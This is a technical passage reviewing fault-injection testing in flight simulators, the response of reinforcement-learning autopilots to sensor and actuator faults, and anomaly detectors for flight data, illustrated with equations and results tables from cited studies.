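Papers often call JSBSim a high-fidelity simulator, which is fair for its equations of motion. Complete equations matter for reproducing effects such as inertia coupling, in which rotation about two axes produces rotation about the third. In the NASA report *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, pilots flew a simulator based on wind-tunnel tests of the F-16, and inertia coupling could make the nose pitch out of control during rapid, large manoeuvres. A simulator with six degrees of freedom can show this, but one restricted to pitch can't.

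But the label doesn't cover the aerodynamic data, which belong to the aircraft and not to the program. Pine Tree Labs' *Subsonic F-16* describes NASA's public F-16 data as the result of subsonic wind-tunnel tests on a scale model, with a simplified engine. Some of AeroBench's own test cases nevertheless set a target speed of 2,200 feet per second at 20,000 feet, about twice the speed of sound, and the simulator returns results for them.

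High angles of attack are the more common problem in fault tests, because a hard-over elevator can push an aircraft there within seconds. Above a certain angle the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. Iscan and Temiz represent this with a standard formula for the lift coefficient, here for positive angles:

*C*ₗ = (1 − *σ*)·(*a* + *bα*) + *σ*·2 sin²*α* cos *α*

The weight *σ* changes from 0 to 1 around an angle of attack of 27 degrees. Below that angle, lift rises in a straight line, and above it the wing behaves like a flat plate. The equation for *M* has no such switch, so the elevator coefficient is the same at 40 degrees as at 4, whereas on a real aircraft separated flow can make the tail much less effective. This matters little in a paper about following a path, but a tester who used the model could learn very little from a simulated recovery from a deep stall. The NASA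 tables are a better basis at low speed because the study focused on high angles of attack.

All of these models also treat the aircraft as rigid, so they can't produce a wobble like that of the PH-LAB's flexing boom. The tester would have to add it as a sensor error.

### The injection procedure

One faulty flight and its fault-free twin take eight steps.

1. Draw the conditions of the flight at random: altitude, speed, attitude and wind. The aircraft can vary as well. AeroBench's test cases shift the centre of gravity by up to 25 percent and scale some aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55 percent.
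2. Draw the fault type, its severity and its onset.
3. At each time step, compute the healthy sensor readings from the true state. If the onset has passed, corrupt them. Give the autopilot only the result.
4. Record the autopilot's command exactly as the autopilot issued it.
5. Pass the command through the actuator model, apply any actuator fault, and use the resulting deflection in the equations of motion.
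6. Advance the true state by one step.
7. Log the true state, the measurements, the command and the actual deflection.
8. When the flight ends, fly it again with the same random seed and no fault.

Of the four logged values, the detector should receive the measurements and the commands, because it would have these in a real aircraft. The true state shows whether the aircraft stayed safe. The actual deflection confirms that the fault took effect, but the detector may receive it only if the aircraft has a sensor on that control surface, as the PH-LAB does. Without such a sensor, a detector given the deflection could find a jam just by subtracting it from the command, which it could not do in flight.

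A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program draws, so a simulated flight and its twin with the same seed meet the same gusts and sensor noise. This works only if the fault has its own random number generator. If a noise fault draws from the same sequence as the wind, every gust after onset changes too, and the tester can no longer attribute the differences between the flights to the fault alone. The tester can check for this by injecting a fault of severity zero, which should leave the two logs identical to the last digit.

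The twin also shows whether the aircraft would have got into trouble without the fault. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, simulated fault-free level flight in the AeroBench F-16, starting at altitudes from 500 to 65,000 feet and speeds from 130 to 1,200 feet per second. Their method classed about a third of this range as unsafe, because the controller suits only the flight condition it was tuned for, and the aircraft could stall elsewhere. Anyone who injected faults at starting points across the whole range and counted stalls, without comparing each run to its twin, would wrongly blame many of the stalls on the faults.

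### Injecting into the loop or into the recording

The procedure above is closed-loop injection, because the autopilot reacts to the fault while it flies. In post-hoc injection, a simpler alternative, the tester takes a recorded fault-free flight and edits the readings from some moment on. This needs no simulator and also works on recordings from real aircraft.

A frozen pitch-rate reading shows how far the two can differ. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the outer loop of the same pitch-holding autopilot commands a pitch rate of one degree per second for every degree of pitch error. Its inner loop accelerates the rotation by 5 degrees per second squared for every degree per second of difference between the commanded rate and the gyroscope's reading. The nose is rising and is 1.4 degrees below its target when the gyroscope's reading freezes at 2 degrees per second.

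| After the freeze | Edited recording | Injection in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope reading | 2°/s throughout | 2°/s throughout |
| True pitch rate | Falls smoothly to zero | Swings between about −2.4 and 2.4°/s |
| Pitch angle | Settles on the target | Swings between about 1° and 3° below the target, once every 2.8 seconds |
| Elevator | Returns to its resting position | Keeps moving |

Freezing the pitch-rate reading in a recorded flight changes only that channel. If the reading freezes while the autopilot is flying the simulated aircraft, the autopilot loses the measurement that damped its corrections. It still responds to the pitch angle, so it pushes the nose up and down around a point 2 degrees below the target, where the commanded rate matches the frozen reading. A real airframe would damp the swing somewhat, but the nose would stay low.

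The gyroscope shows a steady rotation in both flights, but the pitch angle stands still in the edited flight, while the pitch angle and the elevator oscillate in the live one. The live fault may be easier for a detector to find because it disturbs more channels, although an autopilot that compensates well can also hide a fault. The edited flight contains no information about whether the aircraft would have stayed safe.

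Post-hoc editing is exact when the autopilot doesn't use the channel, as with an engine temperature that the aircraft only records for mechanics. It is a fair approximation for small white noise, since the actuator and the aircraft's inertia filter out most of it, and for a moment after any sensor fault begins. In the frozen-gyroscope example, the true pitch rates in the two flights differ by less than 0.1 degrees per second after a tenth of a second, and by more than 1 degree per second after half a second. So an edited recording can support a claim about an alarm raised in the first few samples, but not about one raised seconds later.

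Actuator faults can't be simulated by editing a recorded flight. If the elevator moved during the flight, the recording contains the aircraft's response to that movement, and editing the elevator channel won't show how the aircraft would have flown with the elevator stuck. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors demonstrated on a simulated lunar lander, roughly follows this principle. It edits recordings to add sensor errors, but injects actuator and dynamics faults while the simulation runs. It also adds sensor delay by editing, which is harder to justify when the controller uses the delayed measurement. Such a delay can destabilise the control loop, but the edited recording would still show a smooth flight, only with late readings.

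### Faults that spread through the engine

Even live injection can be unrealistic if the tester adds the error directly to a reading, because a broken part often disturbs several measurements together. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, built a simulation of the Cessna 172P, a light propeller aircraft, in which a fault disturbs several measurements without the tester changing each one. The faults are in the engine, and a conventional autopilot holds altitude, speed and heading, but the injection method would work for other components.

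JSBSim computes the flight in steps of 0.02 seconds, and a set of approximate formulas uses the results to produce 23 readings, including oil pressure, battery and fuel values, and the temperatures of all four cylinders. Each of the 19 faults begins as a physical quantity that changes over time, such as the length of a crack or the rate of a leak. From this the program calculates how much power the engine loses, which JSBSim turns into changes in speed and altitude. The program also calculates intermediate variables, such as cooling efficiency, compression and friction, which the formulas use to produce the readings. A faulty oil cooler, for instance, makes the oil hotter and therefore thinner, so the oil pressure falls. If a tester only added 20 degrees to the oil temperature, the pressure would stay normal, and a detector trained on that data would learn a combination of readings that a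 failing cooler doesn't produce.

The team simulated 80 flights of 300 seconds for each fault and for normal operation, and paired every flight with a fault-free twin that used the same seed. Simulating the twin takes only about 1.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. Subtracting its readings from those of the faulty flight isolates the effect of the fault at first, but the two flights drift apart as the autopilot compensates for lost power, so the method uses only the first 120 seconds after injection.

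A neural network was then tested on identifying the fault, or recognising normal operation, in 480 flights. Its performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 20 classes, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the network's diagnoses of a class that were correct with the share of that class's cases that it found.

| What the network received besides the raw readings | Macro-F1 | Possible in a real aircraft? |
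|---|---|---|
| Difference from the fault-free twin | 0.961 | No, nobody can refly the same air without the fault |
| Difference from the prediction of a second network, trained on normal flights | 0.955 | Yes, if the onset is known |
| Nothing | 0.914 | Yes |

A fourth version, which used the change from one sample to the next, scored only 0.726 because it removes the slow trends that reveal many engine faults.

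The top two rows differ by about three of the 480 flights, so a learned prediction works almost as well as the twin here. Wei and colleagues also conclude that the choice of input matters about five times as much as the choice of classifier, but that ratio depends on taking the sample-to-sample version as the low point. Measured from the raw readings, the better input and the better classifier each gain about 0.05.

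The averages also don't show how unevenly the errors are spread across classes. In the version with the twin, eighteen classes had perfect or nearly perfect scores. The mistakes fell mostly on normal operation and on a fault called "engine requires maintenance", which develops so slowly that it hardly rises above the noise. If the other eighteen scores are all close to 1, an overall average of 0.961 means these two score about 0.6 on average. An alarm has to distinguish between these two conditions, a healthy engine and one with a slight fault. The method also requires the time the fault was injected, which it uses to select its data and to correct the learned predictions by their average error before the fault. The scores therefore measure how well the network identifies a fault when its onset is known, and are weaker evidence of whether it would detect one. The team has not yet calibrated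 the simulation against recordings from real flights.

### Choosing the onset and the severity

Starting every fault at the same time step is the easiest option to program, but it can make a detector look much better than it is. In the lunar-lander experiments, every fault began at step 166 of 500. Mittag and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking fault-free landings and labelling everything after step 166 as faulty. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With no fault present, the AUROC should have been 0.5. One detector reached 0.812, and five of the other seven reached between 0.63 and 0.68. A landing looks different late than early, and the detectors' anomaly scores rose with time. To correct for this, they compare each faulty sample with the same time step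 of the fault-free twin.

Random onsets also help, and they vary what the aircraft is doing when the fault begins, which matters most for a frozen sensor. The tester needs to leave enough time before the end of the flight for the detector to respond, or late faults will unfairly count as missed.

Faults severe enough to immediately wreck the aircraft cause a different bias. After a second or two the readings come from a tumbling aircraft, often outside the range of the aerodynamic tables, and almost any detector will raise an alarm, which shows only that it can recognise a crash. These faults also barely affect the average if the tester pools samples from all flights. At 50 samples per second, a flight that ends one second after onset contributes 50 faulty samples, while one that lasts another four minutes contributes 12,000. It is therefore better to score each flight separately and to stop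 counting once the aircraft leaves the range of the model.

Very small severities have the opposite effect. The flights are labeled "faulty" but are almost indistinguishable from their fault-free twins, so a detector loses marks for not raising an alarm, even though no pilot would mind. When Mittag and colleagues raised the severity of a single fault on the lunar lander from 0.1 to 0.8 of its maximum, the AUROC of one detector rose from 0.608 to 0.927. A tester could report nearly any value in between by choosing the mix of severities, which is a good reason to publish the result for each severity and not only the average.

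Comparing a faulty flight with its fault-free twin shows which fault severities make a difference, but only within the simulated time. In the first section's example, a small gyroscope bias took 50 seconds to push the nose past the safe limit, so the fault would have seemed harmless in a 30-second test.

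## How learned autopilots respond to injected faults

How well a learned autopilot handles a fault depends largely on its gain, which is how much its command changes when a measurement changes. High gain makes sensor noise more harmful but a weak control surface less harmful, so the same gain can help an autopilot pass one of these fault tests and cause it to fail the other.

### From a noisy reading to a moving surface

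Over a small range of inputs, a neural network behaves almost like a straight line, so a small measurement error reaches the command multiplied by the slope of that line. If *K* is the slope, in degrees of elevator per degree per second of measured pitch rate, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gyroscope's noise, then the noise in the command has a standard deviation of about |*K*|·*σ*. With several noisy inputs whose errors are independent, the squares add up:

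(command noise)² = (*K*₁*σ*₁)² + (*K*₂*σ*₂)² + …

Reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that respond steeply, so a small change in input causes a large change in command. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) note that learned policies often end up as high-gain "bang-bang" controllers, which switch a surface between extreme positions and can wear out its actuator. If the simulator has perfect sensors and the reward doesn't penalise surface movement, nothing in training discourages this behaviour, and a steep response removes errors fastest. A little noise near the switching point can then determine which way the surface moves.

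Noise can also make the actuator slower to carry out useful corrections. The PH-LAB's elevator follows commands with a time constant of 80 milliseconds but can't move faster than 19.7 degrees per second. At 100 steps per second, it reaches that limit whenever the command is more than about 1.7 degrees away from its current position. Beyond that point a larger command doesn't move it any faster, so a small correction buried in the noise has no effect during those steps. As an approximation:

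effective time constant ≈ 80 ms / (1 − share of steps at the rate limit)

The table applies this, with invented gains, to the PH-LAB's elevator and a gyroscope with noise of 0.57 degrees per second. Marquis and colleagues use that noise level for a much smaller aircraft.

| Gain *K* | Noise in the command | Steps at the rate limit | Effective time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1° | 15% | 95 ms |
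| 4 | 2.3° | 47% | 150 ms |
| 8 | 4.6° | 72% | 280 ms |

At a gain of 8, the noise adds 200 milliseconds of lag, about two-thirds of the delay that the example loop from Seiler and colleagues tolerates. A loop with high gain usually tolerates less. The PH-LAB's own gyroscope has noise of only 0.036 degrees per second, so with it the elevator would almost never reach its rate limit, even at this gain. A noise test will not show this lag if the simulated actuator has no rate limit.

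### Why bias and lost effectiveness act differently

A constant bias shifts the point at which the aircraft settles but doesn't make the control surfaces oscillate. Loss of actuator effectiveness leaves the measurements correct but weakens every correction, which lowers the loop gain.

A simple controller that commands elevator in proportion to pitch error shows how gain changes the effect of each fault. Its loop gain *L* is the product of the controller's slope and the strength of the aircraft's response. After a slow command, the aircraft reaches a fraction *L*/(1 + *L*) of the target pitch, and a sensor bias *b* shifts its pitch by the same fraction of *b*.

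| Loop gain *L* | Share of the target reached | Share reached after losing 70% of effectiveness | Offset from a 1° sensor bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 75% | 0.91° |
| 50 | 98% | 94% | 0.98° |

High gain almost fully compensates for a weakened elevator, but it also makes the aircraft follow a faulty sensor slightly more closely. Testers who inject only sensor noise will therefore tend to prefer low-gain autopilots, which may cope worst when an actuator weakens. High gain does not help when a control surface jams, and the autopilot then has to use the other surfaces.

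### Six failures on a simulated Citation

The autopilot that Dally and van Kampen built at Delft in 2022 is an early example of a learned controller tested on a range of failures. It has two small networks. The outer one turns an altitude error into a target pitch angle, and the inner one moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to track pitch, roll and sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side). A separate conventional controller holds the airspeed. Both networks learned with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness in the actions, so that training covers many ways of flying. Each trained for about a million time steps on a healthy aircraft with perfect sensors.

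In early trials, the surface commands were noisy when the network set the deflections directly. Dally and van Kampen therefore had the network command only the change in deflection at each step, up to a hundredth of the actuator's limits. For the elevator, that allows at most 0.2 degrees per step, or 20 degrees per second, which is close to the rate limit measured on the PH-LAB. The design smooths the commands and keeps the commanded rate from going far above what the actuator can deliver.

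Without faults, the autopilot flew climbing turns at 40 degrees of bank with a normalised error of 2.64 percent. This figure is the average absolute error divided by the range of the target signal, averaged over altitude, roll and sideslip. Dally and van Kampen then introduced six changes mid-flight without retraining the networks.

| Change | Autopilot's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at −15° | Held the elevator and ailerons at new offsets | Stable, with errors of about 15° in roll and 5° in pitch |
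| 70% loss of aileron effectiveness | More than doubled the aileron deflection | Roll rate up to 6% lower, otherwise almost unchanged |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | Continued to command as before | Maximum pitch rate about halved, tracking still good |
| Partial loss of the horizontal tail | Quadrupled the elevator deflection | Large errors in pitch and altitude |
| Icing | Doubled the elevator deflection | Altitude error of 20 m, speed 13% lower |
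| 300 kg of cargo slid to the back | Moved the elevator to an unusual position | Steady pitch error, large altitude error in descent |

The aircraft stayed stable in all six cases. The aileron and tail failures each cut a control's effectiveness by 70 percent, but only the tail failure caused large errors, partly because the climb required a pitch rate that the weakened elevator could not produce. The tail failure also reduced the aircraft's natural damping in pitch, so the difference in error can't be attributed solely to which control surface was weakened. In the cargo case, Dally and van Kampen trace the steady error to the network's inputs, which include the pitch error but not the pitch angle. The network had probably learned to use the elevator position needed in this case only for steep dives.

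Their sensor test added the PH-LAB's measured noise and bias, along with two three-second vertical gusts of 15 feet per second. The errors stayed similar to those with perfect sensors, and the commands became slightly noisier. This is some evidence of robustness, because the networks had never trained with sensor errors. But the rotation-rate noise is so small that even a network whose output changes sharply with its input would barely move the elevator in response, and the bias of 0.23 degrees in roll and pitch would change the aircraft's roll and pitch by only about that much. The test also left out the 90-millisecond delay in the PH-LAB's rotation-rate measurements, which is more likely to cause instability than the noise or bias.

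The results also come from a single autopilot selected after training. When Dally and van Kampen repeated the training 27 times, only 26 percent of the resulting autopilots flew the healthy aircraft with an error below 5 percent. They could discard the others because they trained in a simulator, but an autopilot from another successful run might respond differently to a jammed rudder.

### Adding a layer that learns in flight

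A network with fixed parameters can tolerate a fault only as far as its training happens to allow. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a Delft master's thesis, adds a layer that continues to learn during the flight. The simulated aircraft is again a Citation. A network trained beforehand stays fixed, and a single adjustable layer *W* turns its output into the surface commands:

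*u* = tanh(*W*·*π*(*s*))

Here *s* contains the rotation rates and the tracking errors. Every 0.01 seconds, the learning algorithm fits a simple model to the latest changes in state and command:

Δ*x*(*t* + 1) ≈ *F*·Δ*x*(*t*) + *G*·Δ*u*(*t*)

The matrix *G* describes how strongly each surface currently moves the aircraft, so it changes soon after a fault weakens the elevator. The algorithm uses the model to adjust *W* in the direction that reduces the tracking error. If the model's prediction error exceeds a threshold, the algorithm stops relying on its old estimates and learns faster.

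Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tried three versions of the fixed network. One used soft actor-critic, and the other two learned to predict the distribution of future rewards, not just the average. The "uncertainty-aware" one of these also added a bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes, so its training favoured risk. The table gives the normalised error for two of the networks in 30-second flights, averaged over pitch, roll and sideslip and over eight random seeds.

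| Condition | Soft actor-critic, fixed | Soft actor-critic, with online layer | Uncertainty-aware, fixed | Uncertainty-aware, with online layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6.3% | 2.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Rudder jammed at −15° | 71.8% | 35.7% | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| Horizontal tail weakened by 30% | 8.7% | 3.4% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Icing | 6.8% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 2.9% |

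The online layer reduced the error in every row, including the one without a fault. Without a network trained beforehand, the same online algorithm could not stabilise the aircraft. The improvement came with rougher control. With the weakened tail, the soft actor-critic version had the lowest error, but all three surfaces oscillated rapidly and strongly throughout the flight. The uncertainty-aware version moved the surfaces more smoothly, but its error was about half a percentage point higher without faults and 0.7 points higher with the weakened tail. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia judged smoothness in these cases from plots, so there is no figure for how much smoother the control was.

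For the jammed rudder, the errors differed greatly between axes. The third network (not in the table) had the best result with the online layer, an average error of 24.7 percent. Its errors were 6 percent in pitch, 3 percent in roll and 65 percent in sideslip. It had recovered pitch and roll almost completely, but no controller could remove the sideslip without a working rudder.

Tests with a jammed rudder also show that one learned autopilot's response to a fault is a poor guide to another's. In 2022, a soft actor-critic autopilot on a simulated Citation stayed stable with the rudder stuck at −15 degrees and completed its climb. In 2026, another one with the same fault failed to track its targets, with errors of 57 percent in pitch and 93 percent in roll. The training and the flying task differed, and the 2026 controller had no outer altitude loop. A fault test result therefore applies only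 to the trained network and task tested, and a team that retrains its network has to repeat the test.

A small tracking error doesn't always mean a safe flight, either. In the icing case, the version with the uncertainty-aware network and the online layer held its attitude to within a few percent while the aircraft steadily lost speed and then altitude. It had no control over the throttle, and its score didn't include altitude. (The thesis names this version the most accurate under icing, but by total error the soft actor-critic version did better.)

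The thesis tests nine faults in its main experiments and a shift in the centre of gravity in a later chapter, but none of these is a sensor fault. This gap is significant because the autopilot learns from small changes in its measurements. If the nose accelerates at 5 degrees per second squared, the pitch rate changes by 0.05 degrees per second in one time step. White noise at the PH-LAB's level would add an error of about the same size to that change. The algorithm combines many steps, so it can average out some of the noise, but a test is needed to measure how much.

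### Relearning a controller after the fault

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha, 2026), another Delft master's thesis, describes a method that relearns the whole controller after a fault. The controller, which is much simpler than a neural network, multiplies each of four quantities (angle of attack, pitch rate, elevator deflection and accumulated pitch-rate error) by its own gain and adds the results. The gains follow from H-infinity control, a conventional method that limits how strongly the worst possible disturbance can affect the aircraft. Engineers normally calculate them from a model of the aircraft, but here a reinforcement learning algorithm finds them from flight data alone.

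The simulation is a linear model of an F-16's fast pitching motion at one flight condition, without sensor noise. The fault halves the elevator's effectiveness, and the algorithm receives the time of the fault, so it needs no detector. To learn the new gains, the algorithm adds a mixture of sine waves to the elevator command for 15 seconds and records the response. Without the sine waves, the data would not contain enough information to determine the gains.

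Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha compared two ways of using those 15 seconds. In one, the old controller flies the aircraft throughout and the algorithm calculates the new gains at the end. In the other, the algorithm updates the gains every 2.5 seconds and the aircraft flies with each new set immediately. Both methods produced gains very close to those an engineer would calculate from a perfect model of the damaged aircraft. But in both, the first update produced an unstable controller. This did no harm in the first method, which used that controller only as a step in the calculation, but in the second the aircraft flew with it and the motion grew rapidly until the next update.

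The relearned controller is slower than the original one. The pitch rate took 465 milliseconds to rise to its target, compared with 217 before the fault, because Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha had lowered the performance goals to suit the weaker elevator. The old controller, left unchanged, still tracked the target about as well as on the healthy aircraft, as expected from a high-gain loop with half its effectiveness. But it did this by moving the elevator faster than the thesis's rate limit allows, and the linear simulation doesn't enforce that limit. A realistic actuator would add lag, so the old controller's good tracking in this test is probably too optimistic.

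### The F-16 throttle study

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (February 2026), Beirami and Islam instead left the learned policy unchanged and placed a filter between it and the aircraft. They trained a network on the AeroBench F-16 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network controls only the throttle. It receives the airspeed and engine power ten times a second and has to hold a target airspeed of 500 feet per second during 60-second flights.

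The simulation updates only those two quantities and fixes everything else at the values for straight and level flight, so the aircraft can't pitch, roll or stall. The study therefore tests speed control under disturbances, and its results don't apply to an autopilot that has to keep an F-16 upright.

Beirami and Islam flew the network in three ways:

- **Alone.** The throttle follows the network's command.
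- **With a rule-based filter.** The filter limits how far the throttle can move in one step. It doesn't check whether the airspeed requirement is at risk.
- **With a conformal filter.** The filter predicts the airspeed up to six steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead and adjusts the throttle if the requirement is at risk.

The conformal filter uses a linear formula to predict the next airspeed from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle. Beirami and Islam fitted the formula to undisturbed flights and measured its errors on calibration data. They found the error size that 70 percent of the predictions stayed below and set an interval extending that far on either side of each new prediction. For each throttle setting it can reach within the same kind of step limit, the filter computes the worst result inside the interval. If any settings meet the requirement even in that worst case, the filter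 applies the least restrictive of them. Otherwise, it applies the setting with the least bad worst result. Because the interval is based on undisturbed flights, its 70 percent coverage may not hold under stress.

A flight meets the requirement if the airspeed stays within a given band around the target during the last seconds, regardless of what happens earlier. Beirami and Islam trained the network once, without disturbances, and then tested it at four stress levels, with 20 flights for each combination of level and controller.

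| Level | Disturbances | Requirement | Alone | Rule-based filter | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | Within 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | Small rate limit, low noise | Within 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | Throttle limit, more delay or noise | Within 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | Different aerodynamic model, throttle limit, stronger noise and delay, sudden change of target | Within 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

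At the strongest level, the network alone met the requirement in 12 of 20 flights. The rule-based filter, which limits the throttle's movement, raised this to 15, and the conformal filter, which predicts the airspeed, raised it to 19. These small differences are uncertain, since each condition had only 20 flights.

The filters slowed the aircraft's response. When the target airspeed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second without other disturbances, the airspeed settled in 2.3 seconds with the network alone, 4.7 seconds with the rule-based filter and 6.3 seconds with the conformal filter. The final error was about 1.45 feet per second in all three cases.

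The fall from 100 to 60 percent is harder to interpret, because the disturbances and the pass criterion change together. The study also reports the average margin by which the flights met the requirement. Under the usual definition, subtracting this margin from the width of the band gives the flights' average worst error in the final seconds. For the network alone, this error is 0.6 percent of the target at the nominal level, 1.0 percent at the mild level and 1.4 percent at both the moderate and strong levels. The pass rate still dropped from 90 to 60 percent between the moderate and strong levels, so much of that drop may come from the narrower band rather than the stronger disturbances. Scoring all the recorded flights against the same band would show how much.

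For the rule-based filter at the strongest level, the study reports a 75 percent pass rate and an average margin of 0.017, which are inconsistent under this definition. With a 2 percent band, no flight can have a margin above 0.02, and failed flights have negative margins, so the average can't exceed 0.015. Either one of the two numbers is wrong or the calculation differs from the formula in the paper.

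The study also doesn't give the size of the noise or the length of the delay at any level, so readers can't compare its "strong" level with those in other tests. The strongest level combines several disturbances, so the pass rates don't show which ones caused the failures.

### Training with noise

A designer can add sensor errors during training instead of filtering a finished network's commands. Marquis and colleagues did this for the CZ-150, a small remote-controlled aircraft that flies at about 21 metres per second. Their network follows a curved path in a six-degree-of-freedom simulation that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each measurement at every step.

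| Measurement | CZ-150 training noise | PH-LAB noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation rates | 0.57°/s | 0.036°/s |
| Roll and pitch angle | 0.57° | 0.0018° |
| Heading | 5.7° | not given |
| Airspeed | 2 m/s | 0.029 m/s |
| Horizontal position | 0.03 m | not given |
| Height | 0.01 m | 0.067 m |
| Acceleration | 0.03 m/s² | 0.038 m/s² |

The noise in the roll and pitch angles is about 300 times that of the PH-LAB business jet, while the noise in height is smaller than the jet's. So training with "realistic noise" can be demanding for some sensors and easy for others. The simulator also delays commands by up to one 40-millisecond step and adds a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second with moderate turbulence. The 2026 study of hypernetworks on the same aircraft uses the same noise for the rotation rates and the airspeed.

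Training with noise discourages high gain, especially when the reward penalises rapid commands, as it does in the work of Marquis and colleagues. White noise changes from one step to the next, so on average it adds

2·*K*²·*σ*²

to the square of the change in the command. A penalty on that square therefore becomes a penalty on the gain *K*, and it grows with the noise. If the training noise is much larger than the noise of the real sensor, the network may become too cautious. By the reasoning in the loop-gain table, it would then also be worse at making up for a weak elevator. Testing a finished network with both noise and lost effectiveness would show how large that price is.

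Passing a test with the same kind of noise as in training is weak evidence that an autopilot can tolerate faults, because a fault may require a response that training never rewarded. Training has already adjusted the network to do well on average under that noise, so testing it on new random errors of the same kind mainly checks that the training worked.

A constant gyroscope bias of 0.57 degrees per second equals one standard deviation of the noise used to train the CZ-150 network. No single reading would look unusual, because about a third of the training errors were larger. But the training errors changed sign frequently and largely cancelled out in the aircraft's motion, while the bias pushes in the same direction at every step. The network receives only the current measurements, so it cannot directly tell a persistent error from a momentary one. It could still correct the effect using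 its position and attitude measurements, but only a test with a bias would show whether it does.

Marquis and colleagues also train autopilots against an adversary, a second network that learns to make the task harder. It changes six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning effects on the aircraft, with limits from flight data on how large and how fast the changes can be. Training alternates between the two networks, and whatever reward one gains, the other loses. This steers the adversary towards the combinations that cause the most trouble, which random changes rarely hit. In simulation, the autopilots trained this way were more robust to errors in the aerodynamic model than those trained with random changes.

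That result concerns the air's effect on the aircraft, not faults in its sensors or actuators. The adversary adds an amount to each coefficient, which acts on the aircraft much like a persistent gust, and the elevator remains fully effective in correcting for it. An actuator that has lost half its effectiveness weakens every correction, and a frozen sensor keeps the autopilot from detecting that a correction is needed. Robustness to a gust doesn't imply robustness to either fault, so both need separate tests.

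A designer could also train on these faults, but they could then no longer be used to test the response to unseen faults. One solution is to keep at least one complete fault type out of training, for example by training with noise and lost effectiveness and testing with a frozen sensor. Training on a fault also does not always improve the response to it. Dally and van Kampen retrained their inner network separately on each of the six failed aircraft, and in five cases it flew no better than the original network or worse. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning on a damaged aircraft with an algorithm that often failed on a healthy one.

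## How an anomaly detector turns flight data into an alarm

An anomaly detector has to find faults in the flight data whether or not the autopilot copes with them. Even if the autopilot copes, the aircraft may have little control in reserve, and if it doesn't, the pilot may have only seconds to react. The detector compares readings and commands with a model of normal flight and scores the mismatch. It adds up the scores over time and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

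### Choosing the input channels

In *Neural Network Based Sensor Validation Scheme Demonstrated on an Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) Model*, Samy and Postlethwaite (2008) monitored the pitch gyroscope of a simulated 40-kilogram drone. Their neural network estimated the pitch rate from the angle of attack, the airspeed, the elevator command and the acceleration perpendicular to the wings. They left the gyroscope's reading out of the inputs because a faulty reading would corrupt the estimate.

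*Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (de Silva, Callaham and colleagues, 2020) describes a model, developed with recordings from 21 flight tests, that predicts the next reading of one unreliable sensor from its current reading and those of the other sensors on board. The fitted model roughly averaged the sensor with three others that measured nearly the same quantity, so it works only while those three are healthy. On one flight, one of the three probably malfunctioned, and the detector wrongly raised alarms about the monitored sensor for a total of about 50 minutes.

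### Scoring the mismatch

De Silva and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate *ŷ* of the monitored reading *y* and corrects it slightly at every step:

*ŷ*(*t*+1) = *A*·*ŷ*(*t*) + *B*·*o*(*t*) + *K*·(*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*))

Here *o*(*t*) stands for the other sensors' readings, *A* and *B* come from a fit to a fault-free flight, and *K* sets how strongly the estimate follows the sensor. The difference in the last brackets is the filter's residual, which engineers call the innovation. The score is the average of its square over the last *N* steps:

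*V*(*t*) = average of (*y* − *ŷ*)²

A sensor that becomes erratic produces large innovations immediately, but a slow drift may produce only small ones because the filter follows it. If the estimate depends mainly on the sensor's own past readings, a drift of *r* per step produces a steady innovation of about *r*/*K*. For example, if a gyroscope's error grows by 0.01 degrees per second every second, then at 50 samples per second and with *K* = 0.1, the innovation is 0.002 degrees per second. Ordinary gyroscope noise on the PH-LAB is 0.036 degrees per second.

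The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings *x* lies from the average *μ* of fault-free flight:

*D* = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The matrix *Σ* records how much each channel normally varies and how closely the channels vary together. Suppose the detector receives the gyroscope's pitch rate and a second pitch rate calculated from a separate pitch-angle sensor. Each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 degrees per second, and their correlation is 0.99. If both read 2, *D* is about 1, which is normal. If the gyroscope has frozen at 2 while the nose turns at −2, each value is still normal by itself, but *D* is about 200.

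The Mahalanobis distance can't detect a delay that affects all channels equally. As Mittag and colleagues point out, delayed readings still look like normal flight, because each combination of values occurred a moment earlier. Kernel density estimation, which scores a sample by how rare similar samples were in fault-free flight, can't detect such a delay either.

A third score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The first half, *f*, compresses the readings into a few numbers, and the second, *g*, reconstructs the readings from them. Engineers train it only on fault-free flights and use the reconstruction error as the score:

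*R* = |*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))|²

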